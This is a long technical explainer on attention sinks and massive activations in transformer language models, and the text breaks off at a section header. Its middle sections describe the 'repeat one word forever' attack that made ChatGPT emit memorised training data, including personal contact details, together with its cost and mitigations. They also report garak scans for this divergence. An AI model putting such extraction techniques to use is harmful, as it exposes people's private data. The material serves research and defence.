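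The first token's key is short, but it lies at a small enough angle to the queries of most other tokens to more than make up for its length. For example, an ordinary key with a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query contributes a factor of 0.5 to their dot product, while a sink key with a length of only 3 but a cosine of 0.8 contributes 2.4.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that works almost like an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it nearly all the attention weight; otherwise the weight goes to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token has the smallest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly any otherwise.

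*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks of this kind can't be solved without a sink. In the paper's task, each sequence contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Suppose a single softmax layer solves the task but, at an ordinary position, gives noticeable weight to ordinary tokens. Its output there can be close to zero only if the value matrix shrinks those tokens to almost nothing. But then the layer has almost nothing to average at the trigger, so it fails. To solve the task, it must put nearly all its weight on the start token at every ordinary position.

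The result for deeper models is weaker and guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that a layer whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the same task without putting any weight on the start token. The task is artificial, but the apostrophe head does something similar.

### How common are sinks?

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the average weight on the first token is above 0.3:

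$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i1}>0.3$$

The texts were $T=64$ tokens long, so if attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive an average of only 0.07. The sink rate is the share of a model's heads that pass this test.

| Model | Sink rate, ordinary text | Sink rate, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% |
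| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% |

The high rates for random tokens confirm that sinks depend little on meaning. Sinks also occur in models as small as a 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, and chat training changes them little. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token in a typical prompt.

Sinks appear early in training. In a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They usually form at the first position, but the training data can move them. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink mostly shifted to the second position. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink formed there instead.

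### How a sink forms

Massive activations are the main clue to how a model sets the first token apart. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. These appear only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they appear only at the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also appear at words such as "and" and "of".

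Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through several Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed calculation to it in every prompt. This turns its hidden state towards a particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward layer reacts strongly to that direction and writes huge values into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers.
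3. Later layers add their own results, but in these coordinates they are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the huge values persist.
4. Before each attention step, normalisation shrinks everything except the huge values. What remains is almost the same vector in every prompt.
5. The key computed from this vector is almost constant too. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to it than to other keys, so the first token gets the highest score.
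6. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers write similar values with the opposite sign, which cancels the huge ones before the final prediction.

The amplification in the second step grows with the square of the match. For a hidden state $h$ after normalisation and a trigger direction $s$, the value written into coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

A hidden state that matches the trigger direction ten times as strongly as another gets a value 100 times as large. The few affected coordinates share almost the same trigger direction, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

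Normalisation then removes most traces of the original word. Suppose two prompts begin with different words, whose hidden states are (2500, −1500, 0.3, −0.2) and (2500, −1500, −0.4, 0.5). After RMSNorm, ignoring the learned multipliers, both are about (1.7, −1.0, 0.0, 0.0).

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven models tested. The exceptions were mainly under-trained tokens for rare characters. These exceptions should rarely matter in a model that always begins with a beginning-of-sequence token, because no other token comes first.

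Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in a similar way. In the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them, so the model processes them almost as if they came first in the text.

#### What marks the first position?

The causal mask alone is enough to distinguish the first position from the rest. When Gu and colleagues trained a model without any explicit position information, it still developed attention sinks.

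*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that the crucial difference between the first token and later ones is variance. Attention computes averages, and an average of unrelated values varies less than the values themselves. Averaging ten independent values with equal weights, for example, cuts the standard deviation to about a third. The first token's values are not averaged with others, so they remain more spread out than those of later tokens. In Llama 2 7B, this difference persists through the rest of the attention calculation and activates a few unusually strong neurons in the second layer.

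They tested this by creating sinks elsewhere. A token in the middle of a text became a sink when they prevented it from attending to anything before it, and also when they increased the distance between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the output vector by the same factor did not create a sink, so the vector's size alone is not the trigger.

The masking test fits both explanations, because a token that attends only to itself also undergoes the fixed calculation that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe. The second test is better evidence for the variance explanation. It also suggests why repeated words can cause trouble, since averaging identical values does not reduce their variance.

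#### What is stored in the massive activations?

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then let the model continue as usual. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions:

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
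| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their usual average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Removing as few as four massive activations left the models performing no better than chance, whereas removing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. But replacing the massive activations with fixed averages made almost no difference, so they carry hardly any information about the prompt. They work like a constant that the rest of the model depends on.

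Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the sinks in Llama 2 7B add nearly the same vector at every position, so some heads may add a fixed correction rather than nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that switch a head off from sinks that broadcast information to later positions. It tells them apart by replacing the sink's value while keeping the attention weights, or by removing attention to the sink while keeping the values.

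### Does a single layer or channel control the process?

Several studies from 2026 agree that massive activations usually appear suddenly, in one early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such a layer in models of different sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the normalisation step strengthens the first token and the feed-forward part then amplifies it much further.

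Attention sinks can form without standard feed-forward layers or a sudden jump in activations at a single layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two layers produce the jump in Qwen2.5 7B, rather than one. They also trained models from scratch with simpler feed-forward layers, or none. These models still developed large activations, but the activations were smaller than with standard feed-forward layers and built up more gradually, over several layers.

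Researchers disagree more about what happens inside the layer. In the gated feed-forward design that Llama and Qwen use, one of each neuron's two numbers first passes through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumed that SiLU barely changes this number for the first token, and they needed this assumption to derive their squared formula.

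Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption in six models by comparing the values before and after SiLU. Only in Llama 2 7B did it approximately hold, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a drop in norm of about a fifth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23 and the norm fell by 84%.

Mao and colleagues propose that a single input channel (one coordinate of the normalised hidden state) triggers massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B this is channel 894. In their main example, channel 894 has a value of 8.8 for the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 for the other tokens. No other channel of the first token reaches 2 in absolute value. To test the idea, they fed random numbers into the feed-forward layer and moved the largest one into a chosen channel. Massive activations appeared when they chose channel 894,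 but not channel 0 or 1742.

If the channel's value $x$ is large enough, the layer's output is approximately

$$y\approx x^2\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the direction in which neuron $j$ writes its result, and $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the channel drives that neuron. For a positive $x$, $\alpha_j$ is zero if SiLU would suppress the neuron. In Llama 3.2 1B, almost the whole sum comes from one neuron, which writes mainly to a few coordinates. In the other five models, it comes from two or three neurons that write to similar coordinates.

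Mao and colleagues make a good case against applying the earlier explanation to all models, but the two accounts have a lot in common. In both, an early feed-forward layer squares a signal that is unusually strong at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out their formula for Llama 2 7B, the one model where the assumption roughly holds, and noted that the details differ in other models. Mao and colleagues and Li, Jiang and colleagues used different approaches, but both identified neuron 7890 in the second layer of Llama 2 7B as important.

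The evidence that every model has exactly one such channel is weaker. The search picks the channel with the largest difference between the first and second tokens, so it would return one even if several contributed. Mao and colleagues say that in a few models the effect does seem more spread across channels. They have no explanation for why training selects a particular channel, and they did not study mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward parts for each token.

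### Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

In ordinary trained models, the evidence mostly suggests that massive activations cause the attention sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers where the two first appear. Massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. They never appeared after it, although order alone does not prove a cause.

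Experiments that change the model directly provide more convincing evidence. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) set the key weights for three coordinates to zero to keep massive activations from reaching the keys. This reduced the sink, while zeroing the key weights for three random coordinates had almost no effect.

Mao and colleagues changed only channel 894 of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B. With the channel at its usual value, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. When they lowered the value to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the share dropped to about 46%. Part of that 46% comes from the way they calculated the share, because the first token's attention to itself is always 1. In a ten-token sentence, the first token's share would be 29% even if every token spread its attention evenly.

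But a model can learn to form sinks in other ways. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each and changed one part of the design or training at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each part of a layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
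| Only predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 count in training | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the second and third rows, sinks remain common even when massive activations shrink or almost disappear. In the last row, the activations are ten times as large as usual, but there are far fewer sinks. So neither phenomenon requires the other, at least not to the same degree.

Results from Gu and colleagues suggest why attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together. They gave each attention head an extra learned key with a value of zero, so the head could put unneeded weight there instead of on a real token. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the massive activations disappeared, with no loss in prediction quality. Sun, Chen and colleagues also eliminated massive activations in GPT-2 by adding learned keys and values. Standard models appear to develop massive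 activations largely because they are a convenient way to build a constant key. If the design provides such a key, the massive activations appear to be unnecessary.

These findings are largely compatible. Interfering with massive activations in a trained model weakens its sinks because that model learned to use those activations to form them. A model trained with a different design can learn to form sinks another way.

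### Are sinks useful or a by-product of training?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from mixing too much information. Every attention layer blends each position with earlier ones, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. If most of the attention weight goes to a sink, each layer blends less.

They express this as a limit on how strongly a small change to the input at position $i$ can affect the final hidden state at position $j$ after $L$ layers:

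$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}$$

$C$ is the largest amplification in any layer. The product multiplies the attention weights, summed over all heads, along one path from $i$ to $j$, and accounts for what each position keeps of its own hidden state. If a sink takes 80% of the weight in every head, a path with three attention steps between different positions contributes only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of what it could without the sink.

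Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. This fits their theory, but Gemma was trained with that token, so removing it may disturb the model in other ways too.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found support for both in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. The results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit the second prediction less well. When they raised the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the sink rate rose only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When they counted only predictions with at least about 1,000 or 2,000 earlier tokens available, the sink rate fell to between 1.2% and 13%.

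They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range predictions. Many sink heads otherwise attend to nearby words, and a sink lets them ignore distant text when it isn't relevant. A model trained only on predictions with a long context apparently needs this less. Most of these models had about the same perplexity as the original, so a model doesn't need many sinks to predict well.

Better-trained models tend to have more sinks. In the same study, doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate from 46.0% to 63.3% and lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5. This is weak evidence that sinks are useful, because longer training could have caused both changes.

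Shi and colleagues recommend reducing sinks rather than eliminating them. They weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model by masking some of the coordinates that enter the attention layers, without training it further. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 53.77 to 54.32, and its score on a set of science questions rose from 86.69 to 87.54. The gains are small, but they suggest that the strength a sink reaches in training is not always the best.

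The descriptions of the sink as "useful" and as a "by-product" are both partly right. A trained model can fail badly without the sink, as the sliding-window experiment shows. But the model needs it largely because attention weights must sum to 1. Models that relax this rule, or that have a separate way to reduce a head's output, can predict about as well with hardly any sinks.

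## Why does a long run of one repeated word derail a model?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, repeated it several hundred times and then produced unrelated text. Most of that text was nonsense, but a small part matched web pages word for word, including some people's contact details. The researchers counted a passage as memorised training data if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of public text. They found more than 10,000 such passages for about $200.

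The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT later began to flag requests to repeat a word "forever" as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. The researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, argues that blocking such requests stops one exploit but doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because the model still contains the memorised text and can still diverge.

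Only single-token words had this effect. Nasr and colleagues measured it in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model whose token probabilities are accessible. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. The effect also varied widely among one-token words, with "company" making ChatGPT produce memorised text over 164 times as often as "know".

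The researchers could not explain this. Developers usually join several documents into one training sequence with a marker between them, so a model learns to ignore everything before the marker. The researchers guessed that a long run of one token might have the same effect, making the model act as if it were starting a new document. In Llama 7B, which also diverges, the last-layer queries of a repeated token became very similar to the query of the beginning-of-sequence token, but this did not happen with ordinary text. This last-layer result does not show where in the model the similarity arises.

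### How repeated tokens pass for the first token

Yona and colleagues traced the resemblance to the mechanism that creates attention sinks. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, each repeated "the" receives about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The norm of its hidden state also grows with the number of repeats, until it is close to that of the beginning-of-sequence token. Their explanation for Llama 2 has five steps:

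1. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key. Each token therefore gives most of its weight to tokens other than itself, if there are any.
2. The first token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output there is simply the token's own value vector.
3. This puts the first token in a different region of the hidden-state space from later tokens. The two regions are so distinct that a single neuron in the first feed-forward part separates them perfectly.
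4. In the second layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to tokens in the first region and write the massive activations that turn the first token into a sink.
5. In a long run of one word, nearly all the tokens available to attend to are copies of the same token. Their value vectors are identical, so the average is that same vector again. The output matches what the first position would produce, and the sink neurons respond to the copies too.

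The fifth step follows from the attention formula. If every position has the same value $v$, the weights make no difference, because they sum to 1:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v=v$$

This probably also explains why repeating a longer word doesn't derail the model. Repeating a two-token word alternates two tokens with different value vectors, so attention returns a mixture of the two, which can never happen at the first position.

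#### The ablation

To find the sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons in the layer by how much each one adds to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token. They then set the top candidates to zero and gave the model 1,200 repeats of various tokens. The norms fell sharply both for the first token and for the repeated ones, so the same neurons must produce both. The researchers found neurons of this kind in four models:

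| Model | Repeats needed to create sinks | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | third | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | second | 7890, 10411 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | second | 7310, 8572 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | second | 198, 2427 |

Llama 3 needs almost nine times as many repeats as Llama 1. The models differ in tokenizer, training data and maximum text length, and four models are too few to separate the effects of these differences, so the increase is not clear evidence of progress.

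The ablation is good evidence about where the large norms come from. It is weaker evidence that the norms cause the drift into other text, because the experiment measured the norms and not what the model wrote.

### Why it takes so many repeats

A prompt usually starts with a beginning-of-sequence token and an instruction, whose value vectors are also included in the average. The run of repeated words has to be long enough to outweigh them.

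Suppose a prompt has $k$ tokens before the run and $n$ copies of the repeated word, and a one-layer model gives every position the same score. The last copy then gives the prefix a share of $k/(k+n)$ of its attention. In the example below, the prefix has 10 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is a single number, 5 for the prefix tokens and 1 for the repeated word:

| Repeats | Attention on the prefix | Output at the last copy |
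|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 90 | 10% | 1.40 |
| 990 | 1% | 1.04 |
| The word alone, no prefix | 0% | 1.00 |

After 990 repeats, the last copy is almost indistinguishable from the word standing alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that this also happens in deeper models. Informally, as the run grows without limit, the final hidden state of its last token converges to the one the model would compute given that token alone.

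For one layer, the proof limits the difference between the two attention outputs to

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. Doubling the number of repeats halves this limit. The proof then extends the result from one layer to the next, since a small difference going into a layer can cause only a limited difference coming out.

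The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The prefix stays the same length while the run grows.
- Information about position affects only queries and keys, and stays within fixed bounds. The rotation in Llama 2 meets this condition. The original transformer's position pattern does not, because it gives two copies of a word different values.
- Attention scores also stay within fixed bounds, so no prefix token can keep a constant share of the attention forever.
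- Each layer is continuous in the sense that a small change in its input can't cause an arbitrarily large change in its output.

These conditions are mild for most current models. The larger limitation is that the theorem describes endless runs, while real models have a maximum text length. It doesn't show how many repeats would derail a given model.

Unequal scores can greatly change that number. If each of the 10 prefix tokens scores 3 points higher than the repeated word, it counts as much as $e^3\approx 20$ copies of the word. The prefix then has 17% of the attention after 990 repeats, and its share falls to 1% only after about 19,900. The prefix probably has such an advantage in Llama 2, where first-layer heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. Even so, Yona and colleagues found that 500 repeats of words such as "cat" or "the" after a short prefix brought the output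 of Llama 2's first attention layer visibly close to its output for the word alone.

### Evidence from other models

The run does not need to be long if nothing precedes it. Gu and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a text consists of one repeated token, every position has the same hidden state in models with rotary or several other position encodings. All positions then develop massive activations, not just the first. In Llama and Mistral models, the sink at the first token disappears because attention spreads over many positions that attract it equally.

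*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. When the input was one repeated word, the norms and variances of hidden states, queries, keys and values became nearly uniform across positions, and each position behaved like an attention sink.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026). They first checked whether models identify the first token by its position code. When they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, the share of attention heads with a sink on that token hardly fell in any of the five models. A repeated word therefore doesn't need the first position's code to imitate the first token.

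Next, in a test like the one by Li, Jiang and colleagues, they forced the token at position 16 of ordinary text to attend only to itself:

| Model | Heads with a sink at position 16, normally | With forced self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The token at the first position normally attends only to itself and gets back an unmixed value vector. A repeated word can spread its attention over many positions and still get the same unmixed value, because those positions hold copies of it. Kiya and colleagues built sequences of 64 identical tokens without a beginning-of-sequence token, then put one different token in first, second or third place. In Llama 3.2 3B, all the tokens developed massive activations when they were identical. When the third token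 was different, only the first two did.

A single different token was enough to protect the 61 copies after it. If all tokens had equal attention scores, it would have had under 2% of the attention by the end of the sequence, too little to matter much in the worked example. Its actual influence must have been larger, which fits the idea that early heads favour tokens unlike the current one. A larger influence also fits the finding that Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of repeats when the prompt had a prefix.

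The pattern was clear in three of the five models. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B it was weaker and depended on which tokens the researchers used. Mistral's result may be weaker because its sink seems to depend mostly on the special beginning-of-sequence token, so resembling the first token would have less effect on an ordinary word. Without that special token, only 3.4% of Mistral's heads have a sink at the first position, compared with 93% in Llama 2. Pythia has a strong sink without the special token, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

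#### Shorter runs

Far fewer repeats can change a model's predictions, though perhaps for a different reason. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave 13 open models up to 30 copies of a noun, followed by the beginning of a new sentence, and measured the probability that the next word would be the same noun. A few copies raised the probability, but more copies lowered it. In Qwen2.5-14B it was 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. When the run was not followed by a new sentence, the probability rose and then levelled off in the three models Wang checked.

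The decline requires exact repetition. Replacing the copies with related words made other related words more likely, but the noun itself stayed unlikely. In the models that predict text from left to right, each copy received less attention as the run grew, while the run as a whole received more. Wang notes the similarity to attention sinks but does not claim the mechanism is the same. Thirty copies are also far fewer than the 450 that Llama 1 needed.

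### Patching the sink neuron

Setting the sink neurons to zero everywhere is not a practical repair, because it would also remove the normal sink, which the rest of the model needs. Yona and colleagues instead changed one neuron, and only after the first position. In Llama 2 this is neuron 7890:

1. When the model reads a prompt, the patch records the neuron's value at the second token. This is normally a value that creates no sink.
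2. It copies that value to every later position in the prompt.
3. It uses the same value for each new token the model writes.

The first token keeps its own value, so the normal sink survives. The patch assumes that the second token is not a sink itself. If it were, the patch would presumably spread the problem to the whole prompt. The patch also stops this neuron from turning a full stop or line break into a sink, as it normally can in Llama 2, but that seems to do little harm.

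The researchers measured side effects on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Each cell gives the score before and after the patch:

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 29.81 → 29.93 | 41.20 → 42.17 | 53.41 → 52.58 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 56.97 → 56.95 | 57.12 → 57.13 | 56.23 → 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 31.21 → 29.38 | 34.15 → 34.39 | 53.37 → 52.26 |
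| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.93 → 69.93 | 68.98 → 69.06 | 69.30 → 68.82 |
| ARC (school science) | 41.89 → 42.15 | 43.52 → 43.34 | 50.17 → 49.66 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, whose average rose by 0.2 points. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 points on average, so the patch may slightly reduce its performance. The table has no results for Llama 3.

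There is less evidence that the patch works than that it does no harm. The researchers show example outputs in which it prevents the divergence, but they don't report how often it succeeds across many words and prompts. Each model also needs its own patch, since the neurons differ. A filter for repeated words would be simpler, but it would miss some cases because the failure also occurs without exact repetition.

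### What the explanation leaves open

Some words did not trigger the failure when repeated. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks. This is puzzling because almost any token in Llama 2's vocabulary develops massive activations when it comes first, and the theorem implies that a long enough run should look like a first token. These words may need more repeats than Yona and colleagues tried. The researchers suspect other factors but do not identify them.

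The account of the first attention layer is also specific to Llama 2. Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral have sink neurons that respond to repeated words, but their first layers behave differently, and it is not clear how these models come to treat a run of copies like the first token. The experiments by Kiya and colleagues suggest that unmixed values matter in several model families, but they don't identify which attention heads are responsible.

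The largest gap in this explanation is how the sink leads to memorised text, and the 2023 results offer part of an answer. Nasr and colleagues took long passages that ChatGPT had already revealed and gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them correctly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has had less training as a chat assistant, completed 75%. Chat training had evidently hidden the memorised text without deleting it. If a long repetition makes the model behave as though it were starting a new web page, some memorised text should appear, because models without chat training produce it in ordinary use.

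But this can't be the whole explanation. When it diverged, ChatGPT produced memorised text about three times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did in normal use. Llama 7B also diverged, yet Nasr and colleagues saw no training data in its output. They suggest that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which increases memorisation. That might explain the difference between models, but not why repeating one word produces so much more memorised text than repeating another.

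Yona and colleagues add an example from Pythia-12b, whose training data is public. After 50 repeats of "as", the model wrote a paragraph about 3D printing that resembles a page in the training data. The wording differs, so this is weaker evidence of memorisation than the exact matches from ChatGPT. Yona and colleagues leave the link between sinks and memorised text to future work.

### Do newer models still fail?

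The scanner garak has two tests for this failure, and their similar names make the results easy to misread. The first, called Repeat, asks a model to continue a run of "poem", "company", "book" or "a". The model fails if it stops repeating and adds other content, and passes if it keeps repeating or refuses. AVID (2026), a public database of flaws in AI systems, has results from February and March 2026 for six models:

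| Model | Passed, out of 36 | Answers with refusal wording |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 32 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 36 | 0 |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | 35 | 0 |
| rnj-1-instruct | 34 | 29 |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 27 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | 19 | 0 |

gpt-oss-20b passed mainly because it refused, so its perfect score reveals little about what would happen if it kept going. Kimi K2's score is better evidence of stability, because none of its answers contained refusal wording. The count of refusals is approximate, since garak finds them by searching for phrases typical of ChatGPT.

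The failures are just as ambiguous. AVID records 17 failures for Mistral Small, but an answer that repeats "poem" a hundred times and then adds a friendly remark presumably also counts as a failure. The scores don't separate such endings from real divergence or show whether any of the added text was memorised. A pass can be misleading too, because the test limits answers to 1,024 tokens and some models might diverge later.

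On the second test, RepeatedToken, AVID reports a more impressive figure for gpt-oss-20b, which passed 254 of 256 attempts. This test sends a string repeated about a thousand times. Under garak's criteria, an answer fails if it is longer than 2,000 characters, contains a repeating pattern or includes what look like invented citations, so a model that does exactly what the prompt asks can fail. That is probably why AVID records Kimi K2 as passing only 54 of 256 attempts on this test, though it passed every attempt on the first.

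RepeatedToken also builds its strings from two tokens by default, whereas in 2023 only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge. It chooses the tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so other models may split them differently. The 254 passes show that gpt-oss-20b rarely gives long or repetitive answers to such prompts, most likely because it refuses, but they are weak evidence that its attention mechanism can tell a repeated word from the first token. Settling that would require measuring hidden-state norms during long runs, as Yona and colleagues did in 2025, and none of these scans includes such measurements.

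## Can attention sinks be removed, and what would that fix?

Several changes to the attention layer greatly weaken attention sinks, and some large models already use such changes. The best-tested one cuts the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% without making the model worse. Researchers don't yet know whether it also stops a repeated word from derailing a model.

### Why engineers want to remove them

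The main problem is that massive activations make low-precision arithmetic inaccurate. Engineers often save memory and time by storing numbers in 8 bits or fewer, which is called quantisation. A simple 8-bit format has 255 evenly spaced values, and the largest number determines the spacing. In Llama 2 7B, where the largest activation is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2, the spacing would be about 20. Nearly the whole hidden state would round to zero, because every value between about -10 and 10 would.

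Sun, Canziani and colleagues list several workarounds, such as giving each token its own scale or keeping the outliers in a more precise format. Separate scales confine the damage to the few tokens with massive activations, but all these methods add complexity. Removing massive activations may not solve the whole problem. Kiya and colleagues, who did not measure quantisation errors themselves, note that earlier work distinguishes massive activations from other outliers that also complicate quantisation.

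Large values can also harm training. In BF16, a common 16-bit training format, representable numbers near 2,600 are 16 apart, so adding 5 to one of them leaves it unchanged.

Sinks also make long texts harder to handle. Software that discards old tokens has to keep the first ones, and models with strong sinks seem to adapt less well when engineers increase the models' maximum text length.

### Four ways to let a head do nothing

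*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* identifies three parts that create a sink, but leaving out any one of them does not stop models from developing sinks. More successful designs give each attention head another way to add nothing, so it no longer needs a sink.

The first two designs add a term $c$ to the softmax denominator. If $s_{ij}$ is the score between positions $i$ and $j$, the attention weight becomes

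$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{c+\sum_{l=1}^{i}\exp(s_{il})}$$

With $c=0$ this is ordinary softmax. The "off-by-one" version sets $c=1$, which has the same effect as adding an extra position whose score and value are both zero. The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than 1.

In the gpt-oss models, $c=e^{b}$, and each head learns its own $b$. OpenAI says this lets a head avoid attending to any token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds only 2,304 learned numbers. The change may be especially useful in the half of the layers that can attend only to the last 128 tokens, because the first token is soon outside that window.

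The third design leaves the attention weights alone and scales down the result. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $o_i$ by a gate computed from the current position's normalised hidden state $x_i$:

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW)$$

$W$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate close to 0 blocks the head's output.

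The fourth design replaces softmax. Its simplest version computes each attention weight separately, as $a_{ij}=\sigma(s_{ij})$, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1.

The earlier example of a head with nothing to fetch shows how these designs compare. The head reads 1,000 positions, and each ordinary position has a value of 1:

| Design | How the head reduces its output | Output |
|---|---|---|
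| Softmax without a sink | it can't | 1 |
| Softmax with a sink | first position scores 10, the rest 0 | 0.043 |
| Constant, $c=1$ | all positions score −10 | 0.043 |
| Learned term, $b=10$ | all positions score 0 | 0.043 |
| Gate | gate input is −3.1 | 0.043 |
| Sigmoid weights | all positions score −10 | 0.045 |

The added term does the same job as the sink without using a real token. It has the same weakness, because it competes with every token in the text. With 100,000 positions and the same scores, the output rises to about 0.82 in the second, third and fourth rows. The gate still gives 0.043 because it acts after the averaging.

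### What the designs do to real models

#### Gates

Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 400 billion tokens each. They measured the average share of attention on the first token and the largest activation, averaged over layers:

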